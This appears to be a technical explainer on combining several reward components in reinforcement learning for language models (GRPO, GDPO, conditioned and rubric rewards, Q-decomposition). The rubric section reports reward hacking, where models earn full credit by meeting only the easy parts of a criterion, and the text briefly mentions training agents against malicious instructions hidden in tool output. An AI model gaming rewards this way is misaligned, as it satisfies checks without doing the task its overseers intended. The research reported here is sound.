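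Their method, GDPO, normalizes each component within the group, adds the results with their weights, and then rescales the advantages over the whole batch of prompts. The last step stops updates from growing as the designer adds components, and without it some runs failed to converge. Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model must choose a software function and fill in its arguments. A correctness component compares the function name, argument names and argument values with a reference, on a scale from −3 to 3. The format component is again 1 or 0. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over five runs, were:

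| Training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation produces more distinct advantages, as the earlier table shows, but it destroyed format compliance. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, though the reward scales suggest a more specific explanation. When four rollouts differ only in format, their totals lie at most 0.75 from the mean. When they differ in correctness, the distance can be several points. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the differences in groups where only format varies. Without that step, those groups have little effect on training.

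For a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. Olaleye and colleagues separately compared the two methods on tool calling, giving reward for the other components only if the accuracy score was above zero. With accuracy and format as components, the methods reached almost the same training reward over seven seeds (0.986 for GRPO and 0.985 for GDPO). When length was added, GDPO reached a higher training reward, and its accuracy on new prompts was 0.446 against GRPO's 0.397, although GRPO's results varied a lot between seeds. With four components, GDPO again had the higher training reward, but GRPO was slightly more accurate on new prompts in the two seeds evaluated. So GDPO's advantage depends on the set of components, and a higher training reward doesn't guarantee better answers.

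### Continuous components

When scores are continuous, exact ties between totals are rare. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) show in *BalCapRL* that GRPO still discards how much each component contributed to the total. They trained models to describe images, rewarding precision (the share of a caption's statements that are true and refer to something visible), recall (how much of a reference caption the model's caption covers) and quality of language. If the other rollouts in a group stay fixed, a caption's advantage depends only on the sum of its three scores.

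BalCapRL applies GDPO's procedure to these continuous scores. It also sets the language score to zero for captions that are much shorter or longer than the reference. In an ablation, Ye and colleagues kept the components and their equal weights but went back to adding the scores before normalizing:

| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Accuracy and coverage (DCScore) | Usefulness for answering questions (CaptionQA) | Preference in comparisons (CapArena) | Average length |
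|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Scores added first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Scores normalized first | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

Training with plain GRPO made the model worse on all three benchmarks than it was before training. The difference is much larger than in tool calling, though it comes from one model of one size.

Ye and colleagues' explanation that normalizing first preserves distinctions between components is only partly convincing, because GDPO also ends with one number per rollout. Within a group, that number is a weighted sum, with each weight divided by its component's standard deviation. Two captions with different strengths can therefore still tie, although the amount of one component needed to offset another differs from that under GRPO. This change in relative influence may explain more of the improvement than the preservation of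 detail does.

### What per-component normalization enlarges and erases

Dividing by a component's own standard deviation gives a rare failure a large negative score. Suppose 1 of 16 rollouts fails a format check. The mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.24, so the failed rollout gets about −3.9 and each of the others gets 0.26. If eight had failed, each failed rollout would have gotten −1 and each of the others 1.

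This can reverse the designer's priorities. Suppose eight of the 16 answers are correct, including the one with the bad format. With equal weights, that answer's advantage before any batch rescaling is 1 − 3.87 = −2.87, while a wrong answer in the right format gets −1 + 0.26 = −0.74. Training therefore suppresses the badly formatted correct answer almost four times as strongly as each wrong one. Even if the designer halves the weight on format, the correct answer gets a slightly lower advantage (−0.94 against −0.87). Adding the raw scores with the halved weight would have ranked it higher, with 1 point against 0.5.

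Normalization can also magnify tiny differences. In the experiments by Olaleye and colleagues, the length scores of all answers that earned any accuracy points lay between 0.61 and about 0.76. If four such answers score 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71, the last one gets a normalized length score of 1.73. One correct answer among three wrong ones gets the same normalized score for correctness. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that GDPO may waste part of its update on such noise, but they have not isolated this effect from others.

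In ordinary GRPO, updates can be unreliable when a prompt's rewards vary little, and the same problem applies to each component once a method normalizes components separately. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, when rewards contain noise, the minimum error in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the variance of its rewards. *TRiMS* (2026) notes that the squared advantages in a group add up to the group size, G, however few rollouts succeed, so one lucky success can produce an update as large as an even split of successes and failures does. It therefore subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which gives groups with little variation less influence.

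Another option is to fix the scale in advance. Ichihara and colleagues estimated each component's mean and spread once, on older translation data, and used those figures throughout training. The models no longer sacrificed accuracy for readability, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. This suggests that putting the components on comparable scales matters more than recomputing those scales for every group. But fixed figures may not suit new data. For instance, Llama's average readability score was 0.43 on news and 0.74 on social media posts.

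Bai and colleagues replace the division with a method that ranks the rollouts on each component, keeps some information about the gaps between their scores but compresses large gaps, and maps the result to a standard bell curve. This stops one outlier from accounting for most of the update. In a small model, the change raised GDPO's score on an instruction-following test from 78.6 to 81.7 and on competition mathematics from 58.5 to 59.7, but lowered it on a set of hard prompts from 14.0 to 12.3.

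Per-component normalization erases priorities that the designer expressed through scale, and no change to the normalization can recover them. Someone who scores correctness from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, for example, may have chosen those ranges to make correctness count more. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence is unsuitable when, for instance, safety should outweigh style. The designer then has to restore the priority with explicit weights or a conditioned reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons with training logs, lists four attempts at per-component normalization, and none beat a baseline that conditioned the other components on correctness. The logs are weak evidence, since one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

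### Correlated components

Per-component normalization equalizes influence only among uncorrelated components. Suppose a designer uses three components, two of which always rise and fall together while the third varies independently. The shared signal enters the sum twice. By the theorem of Ichihara and colleagues for normalized components, the two linked components each have a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, and the independent component has a correlation of 0.45. A designer who adds several overlapping layout checks thus increases the influence of layout without changing any weight.

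*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) changes GRPO's denominator to account for correlation between components. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total, whose square is the sum of all the components' variances and covariances. Components with large scales dominate that sum. CorrGRPO keeps the total minus its mean in the numerator but divides by the square root of the sum of all pairwise correlations, including each component's correlation of 1 with itself. For two components with correlation ρ, the denominator is √(2 + 2ρ). If a designer enters the same component twice, the numerator and denominator both double, so the duplicate does not change the size of the update.

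Within a group, however, CorrGRPO multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same positive factor. The components with standard deviations of 1 and 5 still have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage, and the twins still count double against an independent component. CorrGRPO therefore can't directly help a component that a larger one outweighs in the same group. The factor only changes how much each prompt contributes to the batch. When all components vary and none are correlated, CorrGRPO matches GRPO without division by the standard deviation, up to a constant factor.

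The results are nevertheless good, especially for programming. Hu and colleagues trained models with seven components, including whether the code runs, whether it passes every test and how fast it is. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 14.9% of the problems on the main test set before training, 15.8% after training with GRPO, 16.2% with GDPO and 24.1% with CorrGRPO. The three smaller models also did best with CorrGRPO, by narrower margins. When Hu and colleagues added their denominator to GDPO, the larger model's share on the main test set rose slightly to 17.1%, but the average over four test sets fell from 48.9% to 48.2%. In that combination, the denominator only rescales the whole batch by one number.

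On tool calling, CorrGRPO beat GRPO by 1.4 to 4.2 points on a test set of 80 examples, or one to three more correct calls. On a separate benchmark, it led by an average of 1.1 to 3.9 points. Hu and colleagues also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. A 3-billion-parameter model's combined score for usefulness and security was 60.1% with GRPO and 89.6% with CorrGRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with CorrGRPO, at 79.6% compared with 80.3% for GRPO.

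A more drastic approach, whitening, transforms the normalized components into uncorrelated signals before adding them. Bai and colleagues combined it with their ranking method and raised the small model's instruction-following score further, to 83.6. But the model's creative-writing score fell to 21.5, from 24.0 with GDPO and 30.1 before training.

Whitening can even turn a reward into a penalty. Olaleye and colleagues prove that, with two components weighted a > b > 0, the component with the smaller weight receives a negative weight once the correlation between them exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. They also trained a model on school mathematics problems and gave credit for format only when the answer was correct, so the two scores had a correlation of about 0.98 early in training. Whitening gave the largest advantages to correct answers without the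 required format, and the average format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. With GDPO, which leaves the correlation in place, both scores rose.

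## Why do models satisfy the easy component first, whatever its weight?

Models tend to improve on the easiest reward component first, sometimes at the expense of a harder one, even when per-component normalization gives the components equal influence within a group of rollouts. Liu and colleagues saw this with both GRPO and GDPO, and moderate changes to the weights did little to prevent it.

### Why common answers crowd out better ones

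Suppose that 1% of a model's answers to a question are short and correct, 30% are short and wrong, and 69% are long and wrong. With equal weights on correctness and length, the three kinds earn 2, 1 and 0, and the average is 0.32. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified version of policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes GRPO. In their model, each output y has a logit, a number that determines its probability, and training raises the logit at the rate

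π(y) · A(y),

where π(y) is the output's current probability and A(y) its advantage. If each kind of answer counts as one output, the short correct answer gets 0.01 × 1.68 ≈ 0.017 and the short wrong one 0.30 × 0.68 ≈ 0.204, or twelve times as much. Cutting the weight on length to 0.25 reduces the ratio, but the short wrong answer still gets about four times as much.

Since probabilities add up to 1, the best output can become rarer even while its logit is rising. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall at a mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single prompt and outputs with no features in common. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, learning it can help the model learn the best one too, and training doesn't have to stall.

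Sampling in groups adds to the imbalance. When every rollout in a group scores the same on a component, the group provides no training signal for that component under GRPO or GDPO, and normalization cannot create one. In groups of 16, scores on a check that rollouts pass 30% of the time vary in more than 99% of groups, while scores on a check they pass 1% of the time vary in only 15%.

In some groups, GRPO also cancels the weight. If all 16 answers are wrong, their totals differ only in the length score multiplied by its weight, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the weight. A length weight of 0.25 then produces the same advantages as a weight of 1. GDPO keeps the weight because its final rescaling covers the whole batch. This cancellation therefore can't explain why GDPO also favours the easy component.

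The same problem can occur when the model is rewarded for speed instead of length. In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model that generates several tokens at once, rewarding it for both correctness and speed. When every answer in a group was wrong, speed alone determined the advantages, so training encouraged fast, wrong answers. They therefore kept only prompts with at least one correct answer and enough variation in speed. Without this filter, training eventually collapsed.

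*Ray Interference* (2019) describes a similar pattern in earlier reinforcement learning. An agent learns one component at a time, with long plateaus in between, when it learns fastest about what it already does well and improvement in one component can make the others stall or get worse.

### The mathematics experiment

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 500 steps on DeepScaleR-Preview, a set of 40,000 competition-level problems. They sampled 16 answers per problem, each up to 8,000 tokens long. An answer earned 1 point for being correct and 1 point for being at most 4,000 tokens long, and the two rewards had equal weights.

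With both GRPO and GDPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached almost the full length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness score fell. Correctness then recovered, more strongly under GDPO. After about 400 steps, correctness kept improving under GDPO but declined under GRPO, where the longest answer in each batch also grew sharply. The average length score stayed close to its maximum, so it barely reflected these extreme answers.

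One component can be easier to learn than another even if the untrained model satisfies it less often. On AIME, the untrained model's answers were correct more than three times as often as they were within the length limit. Length was probably still easier to learn because stopping sooner earns the point on every problem, while correctness requires a different solution for each one.

The effect on accuracy depended on the test set. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 55.4% before training to 50.2% with GRPO and 53.1% with GDPO, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 63.7% to 54.6% with GRPO and 56.9% with GDPO. On three other sets of competition and university-level problems, accuracy rose in almost every case, even though far fewer answers exceeded the limit.

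### Cutting the weight on length

If length wins too easily, the obvious remedy is to reduce its weight. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained the 7-billion-parameter model with four weights on length. The AIME results were:

| Length weight | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over 4,000 tokens | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
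| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight hardly changed the share of over-length answers, which rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Under GRPO, accuracy on AIME rose slightly with each cut, but average accuracy over all five test sets stayed between 67.8% and 68.8%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that weights do not reliably set priorities when components differ greatly in difficulty. The reward formula offers a simpler explanation for part of the result. A response that exceeds the limit loses the whole length reward, so exceeding it raises the expected total reward only if the extra tokens raise the probability of a correct answer by more than the weight. At a weight of 1, no increase is large enough. At 0.5 the extra tokens must add more than 50 percentage points, and at 0.25 more than 25. Extra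 tokens are likely to add 50 points on few problems, so even a model that maximized the weighted sum perfectly might have barely responded to the first cuts in the weight.

The early dip in correctness is better evidence of a fault in training. Under GDPO, the model later solved more problems while keeping nearly the full length score, so its earlier behaviour did not maximise the combined reward.

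### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

A conditioned reward removes the payment for short wrong answers. In general, component k pays only if a more important component l has reached a threshold t:

R̃ₖ = Rₖ if Rₗ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

Liu and colleagues gave the length point only when the answer was correct. With equal weights, a short correct answer then earns 2, a long correct one 1, and any wrong answer 0. In the earlier example, the 30% of answers that are short and wrong now earn nothing, so training stops making them more likely.

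Conditioning also changes which answers earn the most reward on average. Suppose the model solves a hard problem 20% of the time within the limit and 50% of the time with more tokens. Under the original reward, the expected totals are 1.2 for staying within the limit and 0.5 for exceeding it. Under the conditioned reward, they are 0.4 and 0.5, so the longer attempt is better. On an easy problem with success rates of 90% and 95%, staying within the limit is still better, with an expected total of 1.8 compared with 0.95. Conditioning therefore reduces the pressure to be brief on hard problems, where the model most needs the extra tokens.

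In training, correctness now dipped only slightly before recovering. The AIME results for the same model were:

| Length weight, conditioned | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: over 4,000 tokens | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% | 38.3% | 56.0% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

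At equal weights, conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but also raised the share of over-length answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. GRPO's accuracy rose less, from 50.2% to 53.3%, while its share of over-length answers rose more, from 2.1% to 29.2%. This trade-off may be acceptable if the length limit is only meant to save computing costs, but it may not be if the application cuts answers off at 4,000 tokens. On MATH, an easier test set, conditioning left GDPO's accuracy unchanged at 93.9% and raised the share of over-length answers from 0.1% to 1.4%.

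Liu and colleagues also report that weights work more predictably once the length reward is conditioned. Under GRPO, each cut to that reward's weight led to more long answers and higher accuracy. But under GDPO, nearly all the change in length on AIME came with the first cut, and accuracy never rose above its starting level.

### What conditioning gives up

A length reward conditioned on correctness gives a wrong answer of 8,000 tokens the same score as a wrong answer of 500. If every rollout in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

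An all-or-nothing reward is the extreme form of conditioning, since each component earns reward only if all the others succeed. Shang and colleagues tested it by adding two constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with either half a point for each constraint it met or one point for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one from partial credit but learned both from the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. But in some unequal pairs, the model learned both constraints quickly from partial credit and failed to learn from the all-or-nothing reward, which can work only once the model produces some responses that meet every constraint.

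Conditioning can also fail to protect accuracy when it takes the form of a penalty. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse a reward of 1 − γL for a correct answer of L tokens and 0 for a wrong one. If n of G answers are correct and their average length is L̄, then a correct answer's advantage, before division by the standard deviation, is

(1 − n/G) − γ(L − (n/G)L̄).

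Suppose two of eight answers are correct, both 3,000 tokens long, and γ is 0.0001. Each is as long as the average correct answer, but the length term still subtracts 0.225, because the formula compares 3,000 with 750, the total length of the correct answers divided by eight. Peng and colleagues call this the dilution of the length baseline, but the baseline is the same for every answer in the group, so it does not change how they compare. The more basic problem is that correct answers lose reward for their length and wrong ones do not. With this γ, a correct answer of more than 10,000 tokens would score below a wrong one, which can't happen when brevity earns a bonus instead.

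In experiments by Peng and colleagues, GRPO with a linear length penalty reduced a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 81.2% to 76.1%, and its average response length from 1,683 tokens to 421. A second model's accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%, and its average length from 1,700 tokens to 224. Their alternative method compares lengths only among correct answers and weakens the penalty when few answers are correct. With this method, the first model scored 85.0% using an average of 1,211 tokens, and the second scored 86.9% using 672.

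*Learning When to Stop* (2025) reports a similar problem in a model that reasons in internal states instead of written text. The length penalty applied only to correct answers and averaged zero within each group, so a group could raise its total reward only by becoming more accurate. The model could still shorten its reasoning at the cost of accuracy. The remedy penalized length only when enough of the group's answers were correct, and rewarded longer reasoning otherwise.

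### Easy components that help harder ones

An easy component does no harm if satisfying it is a step towards satisfying the harder one. In a programming experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 400 steps on 24,000 problems. They rewarded the share of tests that a program passed, and gave a length reward only if it passed them all. In some runs they added a third component that rewarded code for running without errors, whether or not it passed the tests. Running without errors is easier than passing the tests, but also necessary for passing them.

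| GDPO, test set | Components | Tests passed | Programs with errors | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Two | 65.8% | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| | Three | 65.6% | 2.5% | 15.8% |
| TACO | Two | 48.4% | 36.2% | 10.8% |
| | Three | 45.1% | 28.0% | 10.6% |

On CodeContests, the extra component greatly reduced errors with almost no drop in the pass rate. On TACO it also reduced errors, but the pass rate fell by 3.3 points. Even with the easy component, the model made large gains on the harder one, starting from pass rates of 47.3% on CodeContests and 28.1% on TACO before training. Liu and colleagues did not train a version with an unconditioned length reward, so the experiment cannot show how much conditioning contributed.

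*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* reports a comparable result for Qwen2.5-7B, trained using GDPO with rewards for passing tests and for running without errors. On the APPS test set, the pass rate rose from 43.8% to 53.2%, and the share of programs with errors fell from 19.6% to 8.5%.

Scale can also outweigh ease, as when the tool-calling model trained without division by the standard deviation never learned the required format.

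### Rubrics with many scored items

For open-ended answers, designers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. A medical rubric, for example, might have one item for naming the likely diagnosis and another for mentioning when to seek emergency care. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the reward

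R = (w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ),

where gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion k, and 0 otherwise. (Their general formula also allows criteria for faults, which pay when the answer avoids them.) A polished answer that meets many easy criteria can therefore outscore one that meets the single criterion the user cares about most.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, measured how far training with fixed weights improved easy and hard criteria. They called a criterion hard if the untrained model averaged below 5 out of 10 on it, and easy if it averaged above 8.5. On general prompts, the scores before and after training were:

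| Model | Hard criteria | Easy criteria | Pass rate after training, hard / easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.24 → 5.24 | 9.37 → 9.51 | 39.2% / 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.87 → 4.82 | 9.31 → 9.45 | 35.9% / 87.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.74 → 4.27 | 9.32 → 9.46 | 29.4% / 88.1% |

The models improved by far more points on the hard criteria than on the easy ones, which had less than a point left to gain. But changing the weights during training produced a better division of effort than keeping them fixed. When Huang and colleagues shifted weight towards unsatisfied criteria, the smallest model's pass rate on hard criteria reached 47.4%, and its pass rate on easy ones fell by only 0.4 points.

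Huang and colleagues also tried two stricter ways of combining the criteria: a veto, which makes the reward depend on meeting hard rules, and a rule that emphasizes the lowest-scoring criterion. Both gave lower averages over six benchmarks than uniform fixed weights did, for all three models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 40.2 with the veto and 40.6 with the second rule, compared with 43.5 with uniform weights. This is evidence against conditioning as a general remedy, even though it worked well for length and correctness.

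A single criterion can also contain an easy part and a hard part. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions and compared the training judge's decisions with those of three stronger models. In 53,447 cases, the training judge gave credit that all three rejected. In 36% of these cases, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. The model can then earn the full reward from the easy part alone, and changing the criterion's weight would not fix this. A stronger training judge made about a seventh as many mistaken awards, but a similar share of them involved partly met criteria.

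### Does the harder component catch up?

Once nearly all rollouts satisfy the easy component, its reward stops varying and correctness provides most of the remaining signal. The harder component can then recover, as long as the model still produces enough correct answers to learn from.

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the GDPO team, trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a reward of zero for any answer over a 4,000-token limit. Accuracy on AIME kept falling under GRPO, but began to recover after about 100 steps when the team normalized rewards by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's. With further changes, the model regained all the lost accuracy with answers more than 70% shorter than before training. One of those changes discarded prompts on which all rollouts succeeded or all failed. With this change, answers first became much shorter and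 then grew back towards the limit, whereas without it they settled at about 2,000 tokens.

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* reports a less encouraging independent test, in which a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model was trained with a tighter length reward. Answers received the full reward up to 1,024 tokens, and the reward fell to zero at 2,048. Under GDPO, correctness improved substantially only when the length score was close to its maximum. Average accuracy on four test sets, with answers capped at 4,096 tokens, was 47.8% before training, 33.2% after GRPO and 42.6% after GDPO. On AIME, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 8.3% after GRPO and 22.2% after GDPO. The GDPO model's answers averaged only 487 tokens, so many were probably much shorter than the length reward required. A method that reduces the influence of nearly satisfied components reached an average of 49.9%, which suggests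 that the limit alone did not cause the loss. But training lasted only one pass through the data, roughly 160 steps, and a longer run might have allowed more recovery.

Some length rewards avoid the initial drop in accuracy. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that rewards that compared lengths within a group caused a significant drop in accuracy. With simple truncation and three versions of the LASER reward, accuracy and reward rose together throughout training.

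## What goes wrong when each component has its own learner?

Adding the components into one reward hides how much each contributed. A designer can instead give each component its own learner and add their predictions only when the agent chooses an action. This works as well as learning from the combined reward if all the learners predict the results of the same policy. But under a very common learning rule they predict the results of different policies, and the agent may then wait forever beside two rewards when it could take either one immediately.

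### Adding predictions instead of rewards

Each learner predicts a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows some policy afterwards. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a point that arrives one step later counts as 0.9.

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) build an agent from several subagents, each with its own reward function and Q-values. In every state, each subagent supplies a Q-value for every possible action, and a central arbitrator takes the action whose Q-values have the highest sum.

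An arbitrator that sums the subagents' Q-values can find compromises that it would miss if each subagent recommended only one action. Suppose one subagent's Q-values for going left, straight on and right are 10, 9 and 0, and the other's are 0, 9 and 10. The first would recommend left and the second right, but the sums are 10, 18 and 10, so the arbitrator goes straight on.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) proves that if all the component Q-values refer to the same policy, their weighted sum is exactly the Q-value of the weighted total reward. The proof uses only the fact that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

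### The waiting example

Q-learning, one of the most widely used learning rules, breaks the condition. After each step, learner k moves its estimate for the last action towards

rₖ + γ maxₐ′ Qₖ(s′, a′),

where rₖ is its component's reward and s′ is the next state. The maximum stands for the best later action. That is correct for a single learner with the whole reward, since the agent will indeed take the action which that learner rates highest. A learner with only one component picks the best later action for that component, as if it alone controlled the agent, while the arbitrator may choose something else.

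Suppose an agent can take reward A, take reward B or wait. Each reward is worth 1 point and ends the episode, and waiting leaves everything as it was. With a discount of 0.9, local Q-learning arrives at these values:

| Action | Learner for A | Learner for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Take B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The arbitrator waits. The sums are the same on the next step, so it waits again, and the agent never earns anything. Each 0.9 is correct for its own component, since the agent could still take A or B one step later. But the sum of 1.8 is too high because it counts both rewards when the agent can take only one.

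The example comes from *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), which works it out for any two rewards. The agent waits if the discount factor γ times the sum of the rewards exceeds the larger reward. This happens when γ is above 0.5 for equal rewards, and above 0.75 for rewards of 3 and 1. The paper compares the agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it cannot choose between food and water. Breaking ties at random would save the donkey, but it doesn't help this agent because its estimates rank waiting strictly first.

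### Learning from the action the agent takes

Sarsa is a learning rule named after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. It replaces the maximum with the value of a′, the action that the agent actually takes next:

rₖ + γ Qₖ(s′, a′).

Every learner now uses the same a′, so all the estimates refer to one policy. Suppose the learners start with the faulty values of 0.9 and each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. While the arbitrator waits, every update multiplies both estimates by 0.9. Their sum falls from 1.8 to 1.62, 1.46, 1.31, 1.18, 1.06 and 0.96. The agent then takes a reward, because the estimated value of waiting has fallen below 1.

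If the agent settles on A, the learner for A learns a value of 0.9 for waiting, and the learner for B learns a value of 0. The total of 0.9 is correct, because waiting one step only delays the single point. If the agent settles on B, the two values swap and the total stays the same.

Russell and Zimdars show that an agent whose subagents all use Sarsa reaches a globally optimal policy, while local Q-learning leads to suboptimal behaviour. The Sarsa result requires exploration to fade over time while the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Exploration has to fade because Sarsa's estimates include the reward lost to random exploratory actions.

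*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) proves convergence for a variant in which a′ is always the action with the highest sum, even when the agent explores a different one. The proof assumes finite sets of states and actions, bounded errors, and one discount factor for all learners. The learning rate must also shrink over time, but slowly enough that the sum of the learning rates is infinite.

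### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues call a state an attractor if

maxₐ Σₖ wₖQₖ(s, a) < γ Σₖ wₖ maxₐ Qₖ(s, a),

where the Q-values come from local Q-learning. The left side is the best sum that any one action offers. The right side is what the learners would expect in total after losing a turn, if each could then have its own way. They prove that a state is an attractor exactly when an agent with these estimates would prefer to stay there if it could.

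An attractor can form without an explicit option to wait. In another of their examples, an agent in a grid has a wall to the south and three fruits, each two moves away in one of the other directions. Walking into the wall keeps all the fruits at the same distance, for a total value of 3γ². Moving towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two, for a total of γ + 2γ³. With a discount of 0.9, the totals are 2.43 and 2.36, so the agent keeps walking into the wall. An agent can also wander among several similar states without ever reaching a goal.

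A task has no attractors if no action is worse for any component than losing a turn, because the learners then have nothing to gain from a delay. Laroche and colleagues give the example of scheduling, where work on one job leaves the others unchanged. In navigation, however, a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. For tasks with non-negative rewards in which the agent can undo any move, they prove that there are no attractors if γ is at most 1/(m − 1), where m is the number of actions. This limit is 1/3 when the agent can move in four directions.

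But such a low discount makes the agent short-sighted. A fruit reached after a ten-step delay is worth 0.35 with a discount of 0.9, but less than 0.00002 with a discount of 1/3.

### Three assumptions about later actions

Laroche and colleagues compare three ways for a learner to estimate what follows an action. Egocentric planning is local Q-learning. Agnostic planning treats all later actions as random. Empathic planning uses the action that the arbitrator would choose, as in the variant of Sarsa above. In the waiting example, where taking either reward is worth 1, the three give:

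| Planning | Later actions in each estimate | Value of waiting: learner for A / learner for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | Best for that component | 0.9 / 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Agnostic | Random | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Empathic | The arbitrator's (here, take A) | 0.9 / 0 | 0.9 |

Agnostic planning has no attractors, because all the learners evaluate the same random policy. But evaluating a random policy works poorly near danger. For instance, the agent avoids a bridge because it would probably fall off if it moved randomly.

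Empathic planning is optimal if every learner observes the full state. But a main reason for having separate learners is that each can ignore whatever does not affect its own component. A learner that observes only one fruit can't reliably predict which fruit the arbitrator will head for next, so the optimality guarantee no longer holds.

Laroche and colleagues tested the three on Pac-Boy, a maze with 75 places for fruit and two ghosts that move at random. Each fruit adds 1 point, and touching a ghost subtracts 10. The game has about 10²⁸ states, but the learner for each fruit receives only the agent's position and whether that fruit is still there, so it has just 152 possible states.

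With a discount of 0.9, the egocentric agent went straight to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It scored barely better than a simple single-learner baseline. With a discount of 0.4, the same agent was near-optimal, even though 0.4 is above the guaranteed limit. The agnostic agent rarely ate all the fruit. The empathic agent was near-optimal at a discount of 0.9, despite the learners' partial view, but sometimes had trouble with the last fruits.

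The short-sighted egocentric agent learned slightly faster than the empathic one and tended to finish about 20 turns sooner. But when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, it obscured the tiny values the egocentric agent gave to distant fruit. The empathic agent did better even with noise of 100 times the variance.

### Smaller problems and faster learning

Egocentric values can be easier to learn than the optimal ones, even though they are wrong. In a separate test, Laroche and colleagues trained a neural network on the exact values of 1,000 states in a small fruit-collecting task. An agent that followed the optimal values perfectly would beat one that followed the egocentric values perfectly. But the network learned the egocentric values so much more accurately that it performed better with them, and it learned faster still when it predicted each component separately.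 The advantage tended to collapse as the discount factor approached 1, where attractors appear.

In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) rely on this trade-off. They use one neural network with a separate output, or head, for each component, and the agent takes the action with the highest total value across the heads. In the basic version, each head learns by local Q-learning, and they acknowledge that the resulting policy is generally not optimal. They also tested the random-policy values that Laroche and colleagues call agnostic.

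In van Seijen and colleagues' first experiment, an agent had to collect five fruits placed at random among ten locations in a 10 × 10 grid. A network with one head per location clearly outperformed DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with neural networks, although the two networks were identical. The heads did best with the random-policy values. When each head's input was limited to the agent's position and its own fruit, the multi-head network improved further, while DQN got worse with the same restricted connections.

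The main experiment used the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate component for each pellet, fruit and ghost. "Fixed start" in the table means that every game began in the same way, and "random start" that it began at a random point in a human player's game:

| Player | Fixed start | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
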